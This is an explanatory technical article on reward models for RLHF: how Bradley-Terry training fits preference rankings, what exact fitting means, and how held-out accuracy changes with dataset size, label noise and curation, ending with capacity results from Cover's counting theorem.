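# Reward Model Training: Dataset Size and the Exact Fitting of Preference Rankings

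## How reward models learn from rankings, and what exact fitting means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the response. Developers train reward models because nobody has a formula for a good answer and people are too slow to judge every response a language model produces during training. Instead, people judge a sample of responses, the reward model learns from their judgements, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

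A large enough network can often reproduce every judgement in its training data. Statisticians call this interpolation, or exact fitting. For reward models, the phrase can mean three different things because of the kind of data these models learn from and the loss function used to train them.

### From a ranking to comparisons

People struggle to score a response precisely, but they can usually say which of two responses is better, so preference datasets record rankings. To train InstructGPT, the instruction-following model presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt.

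A comparison records that one response beat another on the same prompt. A ranking of n responses contains n(n−1)/2 comparisons, because each response pairs with n−1 others and this count includes every pair twice. Four responses ranked A, B, C, D give six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Nine responses give 36. The InstructGPT reward dataset had about 33,000 training prompts, which at 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt makes roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, so the size of a preference dataset depends heavily on whether one counts prompts or comparisons. The comparisons within a ranking are also far from independent, since all six in the example come from one person's ranking of four responses, and A over B together with B over C already implies A over C.

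### The Bradley-Terry loss

To learn from comparisons, a model needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has a long history in ranking sports teams; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it as the basis of the most common reward-model objective. It sets the probability that people prefer A to B at

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

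The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a reward higher by 1 gives 0.73.

Training uses this formula in reverse, adjusting the rewards to fit the recorded choices. For each comparison, let the reward gap Δ be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(Δ), which is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice the person made. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so a training step raises the preferred response's reward and lowers the rejected one's in proportion to the probability the model still assigns to the opposite choice.

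| Reward gap Δ | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong order) | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

The push at a gap of 0.5 is about 56 times the push at a gap of 5. The push shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. Even when the model already orders a pair correctly by a wide gap, widening it further lowers the loss slightly.

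Reward modelling uses the Bradley-Terry rule under harder conditions than sport does. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard of 130 language models, where 1.7 million comparisons gave each model more than 26,000 matches on average. A typical preference dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response is compared only once. That is too few to estimate a response's score in isolation, so the network has to infer the score from what the response's text has in common with other responses.

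### Why reward levels do not compare between prompts

Suppose a model gives two responses to one prompt the rewards 3 and 1. Adding 100 to both leaves the gap at 2, the predicted probability at 0.88, and the loss and its gradient unchanged. The same holds for any number of responses, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x) doesn't change the difference in reward between any two responses y to the same prompt x. Zhao states this as a proposition and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt.

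If a short story and an answer naming the capital of New Zealand both receive a reward of 3, the rewards therefore do not show which is better of its kind. The comparisons also provide no basis for applying one cut-off across prompts, such as discarding every response that scores below 2. InstructGPT's developers shifted their reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average, but adding the same constant to every reward does not change the relative levels of different prompts. In practice these levels will not be random, since one network computes them all, but the training data never correct them. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would do so, and Sun and colleagues explore that kind of data, but standard datasets contain none.

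### Training data, epochs and network size

Training data are the comparisons used to adjust the network's parameters. Held-out data are comparisons that developers set aside to test the model on material it has not trained on. Developers can hold out every comparison for a prompt, so that the prompt itself is new to the model. InstructGPT's developers went further and split their data by user, so that the test set had no prompts from anyone represented in training. Developers can also hold out only some of a prompt's comparisons, but this is a weaker test because the remaining comparisons can determine the correct answer. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C, D and only the comparison of A with C is held out. A model that orders the other five pairs correctly must also order this one correctly, because its rewards are numbers, and if r_A > r_B and r_B > r_C, then r_A > r_C.

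An epoch is one full pass through the training data. During the first epoch, every comparison is new to the model. From the second epoch on, the pairs have already shaped its parameters, and it can benefit from having memorised them. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that training loss on the preference dataset PRISM fell sharply after each epoch, a pattern that continued in much longer runs, while loss and accuracy on validation data (held-out data for monitoring training) were best after the first. Most published curves of accuracy against dataset size come from a single pass, while most results on exact fitting come from repeated passes or from a mathematical limit that no actual run reaches. Findings from one group therefore do not automatically apply to the other.

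A network is overparameterised when it has enough adjustable parameters to fit its training data exactly. However, if one person preferred A to B and another preferred B to A, no reward model of any size can match both rankings.

### Three meanings of exact fitting

The weakest meaning of exact fitting is order fitting, in which every training comparison has a positive reward gap, however small. Objective fitting requires the training objective to be at its best possible value, or arbitrarily near it, on every training prompt. The third meaning is that the model matches the true preference probabilities, so that σ(r_A − r_B) equals the share of people who would choose A over B.

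A single pair shows the difference between order fitting and objective fitting. Suppose the record ranks A over B, and the model assigns them rewards of 0.51 and 0.50. The order is right, so the model has achieved order fitting on this pair, but its loss is 0.688, barely below the 0.693 of a tie. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest, at 0.313, when A gets 1 and B gets 0. If rewards are unbounded, the loss approaches zero as the gap grows but never reaches it, which is why the definition of objective fitting has to include "arbitrarily near".

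*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) defines the terminal phase of training for image classifiers as the period that begins at the epoch where training error first reaches zero and continues while further training pushes the loss towards zero. For reward models, the equivalent phase begins at order fitting and progresses towards objective fitting.

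*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2023; revised October 2025) uses "interpolating regime" to mean objective fitting. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the objective sums U(Δ) over all the comparisons in a ranking, where Δ is the reward gap and the utility function U is any increasing function. With U = log σ, maximising this sum is the same as minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. The 2023 version assumes a network so heavily overparameterised that it maximises each prompt's objective exactly. This is a much stronger assumption than getting every pair in the right order, and Song, Cai and colleagues use it to derive reward collapse, in which every prompt ends up with the same set of reward values.

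In this bounded setting, objective fitting does not even guarantee strict order fitting. With four ranked responses and the log-sigmoid utility, the best possible rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Raising the second reward to match the first lowers the utility of that comparison, where the slope is at most 0.5, but raises the utility of the comparisons with the third and fourth, where the slopes sum to at least 0.54. The exact optimum therefore contains ties that were not in the person's ranking. Without the bounds this cannot happen, because a total loss near zero on a consistent ranking forces every gap to be large and positive.

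### What a single label does to the predicted probability

Optimising the loss perfectly can move a reward model away from the true preference probabilities. Suppose 70 people in 100 would prefer A to B. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives the ideal reward gap as the log-odds of the true preference probability, which here is finite: log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But if the dataset holds only one judgement of this pair, "A over B", the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the predicted probability approaches 1.

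A model that widens the gap too far predicts new judgements poorly. With the ideal gap of 0.85, the average loss is 0.61 when new people judge the pair. With a gap of 5, the training loss is only 0.0067, but the average loss on new people is 1.51, more than twice that of a coin toss. This is because three in ten of them disagree with a prediction the model made with 99 per cent confidence. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats this drift of predicted probabilities towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models.

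When a pair has only one label, that label may reflect the minority preference. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, so that people prefer the first to either of the others about 73 per cent of the time. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one of the first with the third. The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the reward gap between the first two options. The fitted gap between the first and third goes to plus infinity if the first wins their single comparison, which has probability 0.73, and to minus infinity if it loses, which has probability 0.27. If it loses, the fitted model ranks the third option above the best one. This result assumes that each option's reward can be adjusted independently and that the objective is fully optimised, so it does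 not describe a neural network trained for a single pass.

Repeated labels fix this problem. If ten people judge the pair and seven choose A, the loss is lowest at a finite reward gap of 0.85. Objective fitting then reproduces the observed shares, but order fitting becomes impossible because three of the ten records contradict the other seven. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally that the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the whole distribution of comparisons rather than a finite sample, equals a constant plus a measure of the distance between the true and predicted probabilities. Minimising it therefore recovers the true probabilities whenever some set of rewards can express them. No set can if, for example, people prefer A to B and B to C at 70 to 30 each but A to C at 60 to 40, because the Bradley-Terry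 rule implies about 84 to 16 for A over C.

Repeated labels for the same pair are not strictly necessary, because similar pairs can provide the same information. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward varies smoothly with the features of the text and the network satisfies certain regularity conditions, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, even with one label per pair. The proof relies on averaging noisy labels across similar responses, and a model that drives the loss on each contested label to zero no longer does this averaging, at least on the pairs it trained on.

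How much this matters depends on how often people disagree, and they disagree a lot. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. If every pair were equally contested and labelers judged independently, this rate would mean a split of roughly 84 to 16 on each pair, though real datasets surely mix obvious pairs with pairs that divide labelers almost evenly. A majority vote does not remove the ambiguity. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that, on part of the MultiPref dataset, most experts and most crowd workers prefer opposite responses in about one comparison in eleven.

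Sun and colleagues argue that the probabilities don't matter, since a reward model only has to put responses in the right order for the language model to improve. This is correct when a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, because stretching all the gaps between rewards doesn't change which response is highest. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps matters. Training normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Zhao derives the ideal result, in which the odds of producing A instead of B are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap between A and B and β is the weight of the penalty. At β = 1, the gap of 0.85 that matches a 70 to 30 split multiplies the odds by 2.3, while a gap of 5, from fitting a single label too hard, multiplies them by 148.

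## How held-out accuracy changes with the amount of preference data

A reward model that orders every training comparison correctly can still misjudge new ones, so developers also test it on held-out comparisons. Held-out accuracy is the share of these in which the preferred response receives the higher reward. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and a perfect score is out of reach because people disagree. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, the agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers would imply a split of 84 to 16. A model that always chose the majority's favourite would then match only 84 per cent of new labels. Some studies instead report held-out loss, the average Bradley-Terry loss on the held-out comparisons, which also depends on the size of the reward gaps.

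Most of the curves below come from a single epoch, and these runs do not aim at order fitting or objective fitting.

### The early measurements

In OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) estimated that each doubling of their data, up to about 65,000 comparisons, raised validation accuracy by roughly 1.1 points. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) cite this estimate without giving the number of training epochs. They contrast it with Meta's Llama 2 project, in which reward model accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million comparisons.

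In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) fitted a formula relating held-out accuracy to both data and model size. At each turn of a conversation with a language model, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies, which gave about 96,000 comparisons. The researchers trained reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters for one epoch each. Each prompt had only one pair of replies, so every held-out comparison was on a new prompt, although successive turns of a conversation share their opening text.

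When a reward model is trained for one epoch at a fixed learning rate, a single run is enough to plot held-out accuracy against dataset size. After 10,000 comparisons, the model is the same as one trained on a dataset of 10,000, so its held-out accuracy at that point is the value for that dataset size. This doesn't hold with several epochs, because a model on its second pass has already seen all the data.

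The fitted formula is

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / (8 × 10^4)),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The base of the logarithm does not appear beside the formula. Elsewhere in the appendices, however, log(64) is about 4.2 and (log 10)/400 is about 1/174, and both are true only of natural logarithms. Doubling D therefore adds 0.015 × 0.693, or 1.04 points, and doubling P adds 0.49 points. With base 10 the gains would be 0.45 and 0.21 points.

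The gain of 1.04 points is close to Stiennon's 1.1. Bai and colleagues raise the practical question of whether to pay for more data or a larger model. Under the formula, matching the gain from doubling the data takes about 4.4 times the parameters.

Accuracy cannot keep rising by a fixed amount with each doubling of the data, since it would eventually pass 100 per cent. Even gains well below that limit require far more data. For a model with 100 billion parameters, going from 72 to 80 per cent would take about 207 times as much data, or 16.6 million comparisons. The formula behind this estimate is based on fewer than 100,000 comparisons.

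### Where the simple rule fails

Bai and colleagues also trained reward models on the summarisation comparisons that Stiennon's team had collected, again for one epoch. They found no simple law that held across all model sizes. Behaviour changed sharply somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and they suggest this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters had generated the data. The estimate of 1.1 points per doubling may still hold for a model of a given size.

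Accuracy also depends on the type of comparison. The same team collected harmlessness data by having crowdworkers try to provoke harmful replies. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. Adding comparisons of one type can therefore lower accuracy on a test of the other.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs from a dataset are in the test set. It fell when the researchers kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and fell further as they raised the threshold. Good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contain fewer of them, and two replies that both score highly tend to have similar rewards. A reward model that is 72 per cent accurate on ordinary replies may be less accurate on replies from a better language model.

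Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets, which contain 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons each. They do not report the number of epochs. The accuracy gain from doubling the training data, measured on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, varied with the dataset, and the gain was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter models than for the other two sizes. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, had the highest average gain, at 2.4 to 4.7 per cent depending on the model.

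Results were worse on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety comparisons that does not come from any of the four datasets. More training data often made no difference there and sometimes reduced accuracy. At every size, the best training dataset tended to be UltraFeedback for chat, HH-RLHF (the public release of Anthropic's data) for reasoning, and SafeRLHF for safety. In one case, training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave higher accuracy than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

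Shen and colleagues also report that 10 to 25 per cent of HH-RLHF is enough to reach 95 per cent of the accuracy that the full dataset gives. Steady logarithmic growth would produce the same figure, so this result doesn't show that accuracy plateaus. If a model reaches 72 per cent on the full data, the Anthropic formula predicts that training on a tenth of the data lowers accuracy by 0.015 × ln 10, or 3.5 points. That leaves 68.5 per cent, which is 95 per cent of 72. Because guessing already gives 50 per cent, the share of final accuracy overstates what a small dataset can do.

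### Wrong labels as lost data

Random labelling errors have much the same effect as a smaller dataset. If 30 per cent of labels are flipped at random, the average preference for the better response in the labels falls to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 times its original strength. Detecting this weaker preference takes roughly 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels. On the Anthropic slope, cutting the data by a factor of 6.25 lowers held-out accuracy by only about 2.7 points.

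When Shen and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the labels, the losses were somewhat larger than this, but still modest in most cases. Models trained on UltraFeedback and on votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena kept 92 to 95 per cent of their peak accuracy. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters did worst, keeping 79 per cent on HH-RLHF. The paper describes all four datasets as fairly robust, but this loss is serious. If the model's peak accuracy was around 70 per cent, it fell to about 55 per cent, which is close to guessing. The flipped labels also pulled predicted probabilities towards one half, which accuracy does not measure.

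### Votes in place of annotators

Hiring people to make millions of comparisons is expensive. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, instead used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question they drew two answers with different vote totals and treated the one with more votes as preferred, which gave about 15 million comparisons. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one epoch and measured the loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

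They looked for a power law, in which every doubling of the data multiplies the loss by the same factor. In the Anthropic formula, every doubling instead adds the same number of points to accuracy. Whether a power law appeared depended on the test set and model size.

| Test sets | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3): responses with planted errors, or fluent but off-topic or incomplete | Power law | Power law | Power law |
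| Objective (6): coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, with checkable answers | No improvement on any set | Weak power law on two sets; rising loss on some harder ones | Power law on all six |
| Subjective (3): preferences of the public, of trained annotators and of GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The subjective result is awkward because reward models are meant to predict what people prefer. Wang and colleagues attribute part of it to answer length. Very early in training, their model was right on 82 per cent of held-out StackExchange comparisons in which the longer answer was preferred, but on only 57 per cent of those in which the shorter one was. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Most of the later improvement therefore came from pairs in which the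 shorter answer was preferred. If a test set's judges favour long answers, a model that relies less on length can lose accuracy even as its other judgements improve.

Length and formatting are only part of the explanation. When the researchers corrected for them statistically, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on two of the three subjective sets, but more training data still did not help. Their correction also refits the overall scale of the reward gaps, so gaps that are uniformly too wide, which raise the loss without changing the ranking, cannot explain the flat curves either. Wang and colleagues leave the question open but suspect further conflicts between forum votes and the judges' criteria.

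Their 72-billion-parameter run also had a sudden drop in training loss at about 12.6 million comparisons, along with a brief spike in the gradient. They interpret this as a sign that the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. A single event in a single run is weak evidence for that, and the drop and spike could be an accident of optimisation.

The RewardBench score depended heavily on which forum the comparisons came from. In a preliminary test, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 comparisons from each of three sites. The average was 84.4 for StackExchange, 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Comparisons from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3, so StackExchange's advantage did not come from covering more topics.

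The forum data also changed how much a later dataset could add. Wang and colleagues trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without first training them on the StackExchange data. When the later dataset was HelpSteer2, with only 7,000 comparisons, the StackExchange training raised accuracy on pairs of mathematics answers from 69.9 to 77.2 per cent. When it was RLHFlow, with 800,000, accuracy rose from 79.4 to 83.0 per cent. On some other tests, the StackExchange training made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy. The later runs lasted at least two epochs, and the researchers kept the version with the lowest validation loss, so these models were not trained to an exact fit.

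### Curation against volume

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether more preference data is enough to improve a reward model. They started with a seed model trained on a small, carefully selected dataset and added public comparisons from a pool of 16 million. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not raise the model's score on a set of benchmarks. Adding curated comparisons raised the score steadily, and the largest curated batch produced the largest gain.

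Their curation had two stages. In the first, human annotators checked labels using search engines and language models. The team then looked for more comparisons like those the current reward model got wrong, and language models labelled them using human-labelled examples as a guide. Eight rounds of this produced about a million comparisons. The second stage filtered tens of millions more without new human labels. One filter kept a comparison if the best reward model so far agreed with its label, and sent the rest to language models for a new judgement. A second filter used a reward model trained only on human-verified data.

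In a controlled test of the first round, human curation raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. In a separate test of annotation methods, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the seed model by 0.4 points, while people who followed the full protocol, including the outside tools, improved it by 3.2. On the Anthropic slope, a gain of 3.2 points would take about eight times the data, though that slope describes a different test.

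The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks after training on 26 million curated comparisons. It averaged 88.6 when the team added comparisons from the 14 million they had discarded, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. The swap made these comparisons useful without changing their texts, so the labels seem to have been a larger problem than the texts.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that reward models tolerate random label errors. The pipeline discarded 14 million of 40 million comparisons, or 35 per cent. If 35 per cent of labels were wrong at random, 12 million comparisons would still provide as much information as about 1.1 million clean ones, far more than the seed dataset contains. The errors in public datasets more likely follow a pattern. Language models labelled many of these comparisons, and if they share a preference for a certain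 style, adding more of their labels will reinforce that preference instead of averaging it out. The experiment does not test this explanation directly.

The curation curves also don't isolate the effect of dataset size, because each new point adds both more data and another round of checking. The early experiments ran for one epoch. For the final runs, Liu and colleagues report a batch size of 10,240 comparisons and a constant learning rate, but don't give an epoch count with them.

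Results on the same data also varied widely with the base model. Reward models built on Qwen3 and trained on the 26 million comparisons averaged 70.9 with 0.6 billion parameters and 79.3 with 8 billion, a gain of about 2.2 points per doubling in size. That is more than four times the parameter effect in the Anthropic formula. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters reached 85.8 on the same data.

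### Training without preference labels

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used no preference labels in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They split passages of mathematical web text in two and treated the first part as a prompt. The true continuation was the preferred response, and the continuations of the other passages in the same training batch were the rejected ones. The training loss was Bradley-Terry plus a penalty on very large positive or negative rewards.

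Fan and colleagues trained on 11 million tokens (words or parts of words), or about 7,200 passages of 1,536 tokens each. Each batch had 32 passages, and each true continuation counted as better than the other 31, so the run contained roughly 220,000 comparisons. Accuracy on both versions of RewardBench rose steadily during the run, but they did not fit a scaling law. On the harder second version, training raised the best model's accuracy by an average of 7.7 points overall and by 16.1 points on mathematics.

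These gains are measured at the best point of each curve, so they are somewhat optimistic. The final scores were also low. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 36.2 on RewardBench 2, whereas the Skywork model of the same size reached 74.7.

With the amount of text fixed, batches of 8, 16 and 32 passages gave average gains of 1.0, 6.7 and 7.7 points. Larger batches create more comparisons from the same text (roughly 50,000, 107,000 and 222,000) but also mean fewer training steps, so the extra comparisons may not be the only cause. The difficulty of the comparisons made an even clearer difference. The gain was 7.7 points when the researchers allowed passages to break mid-sentence and 0.8 when they kept sentences whole. They attribute the larger gain to rejected continuations that more often came from the same document and were therefore harder to rule out.

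Training on web text also helped prepare the model for ordinary preference data. A mixture of four curated datasets raised the score by 6.5 points when training started from the plain Llama model, by 10.4 points when it started from the model already trained on web text, and by 13.1 points when it started from a version of Llama tuned to follow instructions.

### Bounds on accuracy

Theorists have studied which properties of a dataset determine how many comparisons a reward model needs. Pukdee and colleagues assume that true rewards exist and that people choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry rule. A model then orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the reward gap is smaller than the true gap. An error of 1.5 leaves the order intact if the true gap is 2, but an error of 0.5 can reverse it if the true gap is 0.3.

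Their bound follows from this observation. For any threshold k above zero, with high probability,

accuracy ≥ Pr(true gap is at least k) − C × complexity / (k² × connectivity),

where C is a constant and accuracy means agreement with the true order, not with noisy labels. The first term is the share of test pairs whose true gap is at least k, ignoring sign. The second limits the share of pairs on which the model's error exceeds k. The bound holds for every k, so one can use whichever value gives the best guarantee.

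Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons determine the rewards that matter in the test. Suppose a dataset compares A with B and C with D, but never compares responses across the two pairs. Adding 10 to the rewards of both A and B leaves the reward gap within each pair unchanged but can reverse the order of A and C. If each response's reward can vary independently, connectivity is zero and the bound is useless. Comparing B with C would connect the two pairs. In a neural network, similarities between texts can also connect them.

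For a typical class of functions of fixed size, the complexity term falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The rate at which the bound on accuracy improves depends on how many pairs have small true gaps. If small gaps are about as common as slightly larger ones, choosing the best k makes the bound on the shortfall from perfect accuracy shrink as n^(−1/6), so halving that bound takes 64 times as much data. Actual accuracy can improve faster than the bound, but it will probably improve slowly when many pairs are nearly tied.

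Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data with 16 items and a small two-layer network trained for 200 epochs. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When they altered the preferences so that no set of rewards could express them, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, because more data does not remove error that comes from the Bradley-Terry rule itself.

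They then trained linear reward models on text representations from a fixed Llama model, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets. They evaluated all the models on the same test set, drawn from UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
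| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

Accuracy varied by eight points across the four datasets, even with the number of comparisons held constant. SHP produced higher accuracy than the two safety-heavy datasets despite its smaller gaps, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. But SafeRLHF produced slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test came from its own source. Four datasets are too few to separate these influences.

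Sun and colleagues give a convergence rate for a neural network that takes fixed text embeddings as input. They measure error as the distance between true and predicted probabilities, capped so that a single overconfident mistake can't make it infinite. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks as n to the power −s/(s + d), where n is the amount of data, d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and s reflects how smooth the true preferences are. With s = 4 and d = 4, the exponent is −1/2, so four times the data halves the bound. With the same s and d = 4,000, the exponent is about −0.001, and halving the bound would take around 2^1000 times the data. The theorem guarantees eventual convergence, but for embeddings of realistic size it gives no useful estimate of how much data to collect unless the true reward is extremely smooth.

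### Whether the bounds allow exact fitting

Neither theorem helps with a network large enough to fit any set of labels. The bound from Pukdee and colleagues applies to the function that minimises the training loss. It has no explicit limit on network size, but its complexity term, which includes the Rademacher complexity, imposes one indirectly. To compute the Rademacher complexity, one assigns a random direction to each training pair, finds the reward function whose gaps best match those directions, and averages the result over many random assignments. If a network can always produce a gap of at least 1 in the assigned direction, its Rademacher complexity is at least 1, however many comparisons there are. The complexity term then stops shrinking, and the bound no longer guarantees that more data will help.

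The theorem from Sun and colleagues covers every network in a restricted family whose training loss is close enough to the family's minimum. Its conditions must exclude any family flexible enough to fit any training labels and behave arbitrarily on all other pairs. Some networks in such a family would reach the minimum training loss and still predict new preferences badly, which would contradict the theorem.

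## When a model can fit every training ranking

Standard guarantees on held-out accuracy are no longer useful once a network can fit any set of labels. Whether a model can fit every training ranking depends on how much data there is, how flexible the model is and how consistent the labels are. For a model with fixed features, there is an exact answer to whether such a fit exists. Unlimited passes over the data could at most reach that fit, and a single epoch will usually stop well short of it.

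### Comparisons as inequalities

One kind of reward model uses a pretrained language model to turn each prompt x and response y into d numbers, the features φ(x, y). Training keeps these features fixed and adjusts only the d weights w of a final linear layer, the reward head. The reward is w · φ(x, y), the weighted sum of the features.

Each comparison has a difference vector z, which is the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. The reward gap is w · z, so order fitting means finding one w that makes w · z positive for every training comparison.

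If rewards are unbounded, scaling up any such w also leads towards objective fitting, because it widens every gap by the same factor.

### Cover's counting theorem

In the 1960s the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how often a set of inequalities like this has a solution. His theorem assumes that the difference vectors are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. There are 2^N ways to label N comparisons, and the number that a linear head can fit is

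C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N−1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d − 1.

Orhan (2014) proves this in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one comparison at a time. Each labelling the head can already fit extends to the new comparison in at least one way. It extends in two ways if some w that fits it scores the new pair as a tie, because a slight change to w can then break the tie in either direction. Requiring a tie removes one of the d degrees of freedom, so C(N, d−1) labellings extend in two ways. This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying it repeatedly gives the formula.

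Dividing by 2^N gives the chance that the head can fit random labels, which equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With N = 2d there are 2d − 1 tosses, and by symmetry the chance is exactly one half. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, describes this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight.

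Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters commonly have a width of d = 4,096, which puts the halfway point at 8,192 comparisons. Random labels are certain to fit up to 4,096 comparisons. The chance of a fit is still 98 per cent at 8,000 comparisons but drops to about 1 per cent at 8,400.

Fitting every training ranking determines very little about how a model will order new pairs. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some solutions put it on one side of the boundary and some on the other. For a reward model, this means that weights fitting all the training data can order the new pair either way. If all the labellings that the head can fit are equally likely, the share of ambiguous new pairs is C(N, d−1) / C(N, d), which is 98 per cent for d = 4,096 and N = 8,192. As Cover points out, the calculation does not account for any tendency of the training algorithm to choose good solutions.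 It also assumes that the labels have no pattern to learn.

### Labels with a real signal

Real preferences have a pattern, which makes them easier to fit. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculated the threshold for Gaussian features and labels that follow a logistic model. For comparisons, this model is the Bradley-Terry rule with a true linear reward, and the threshold depends only on γ, the standard deviation of the true reward gap across pairs.

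At γ = 0 the labels are pure noise, and the threshold is Cover's 2d. At γ = 2 the labels match the true order 78 per cent of the time, and two independent labelers would agree on about 70 per cent of pairs, close to the 72.6 per cent among InstructGPT's labelers. The threshold is then about 2.9d, or 11,900 comparisons at d = 4,096. As γ grows, the threshold rises without limit, because a linear head can always fit noiseless labels from a linear reward. Candès and Sur also simulated datasets of 4,000 examples and used linear programming to check whether each could be fitted exactly. Exact fits stopped being possible at the threshold given by the formula.

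Anthropic's 96,000 helpfulness comparisons are about eight times the threshold of 11,900. That threshold assumes Gaussian features, which text features are not, so it is only a guide. But the margin is wide enough that a head of width 4,096 on fixed features probably could not fit every ranking in the data. A reward model that did fit them all would have to change its features during training.

### Why rankings are different

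Cover's theorem suits datasets with one pair of responses per prompt, but longer rankings violate its assumption. Five ranked responses give ten comparisons, but the difference vector for A over C is the sum of the vectors for A over B and B over C, and all ten vectors are linear combinations of four of them. The labels also depend on one another. Ten independent labels could be assigned in 1,024 ways, but only 120 of these correspond to an order of the five responses.

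In *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, Cover (1967) counted the orders that a linear function can give a set of points. A linear head can produce every order of n responses in general position when the number of features, d, is at least n − 1. For five responses, it can produce 20 of the 120 orders with two features, 72 with three and all 120 with four.

The same count extends to many prompts if the only linear dependences are those within each ranking. On average, a random ranking of five responses uses up 1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5, or about 2.7, of the d dimensions, whereas a single random comparison uses up 1/2. With 4,096 features, the chance of order fitting therefore falls to one half at roughly 1,500 rankings. These rankings contain 15,000 comparisons, nearly twice the 8,192 that the head can fit as separate pairs, but they come from far fewer prompts. Interpreting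 a threshold stated in comparisons therefore requires knowing the length of the rankings.

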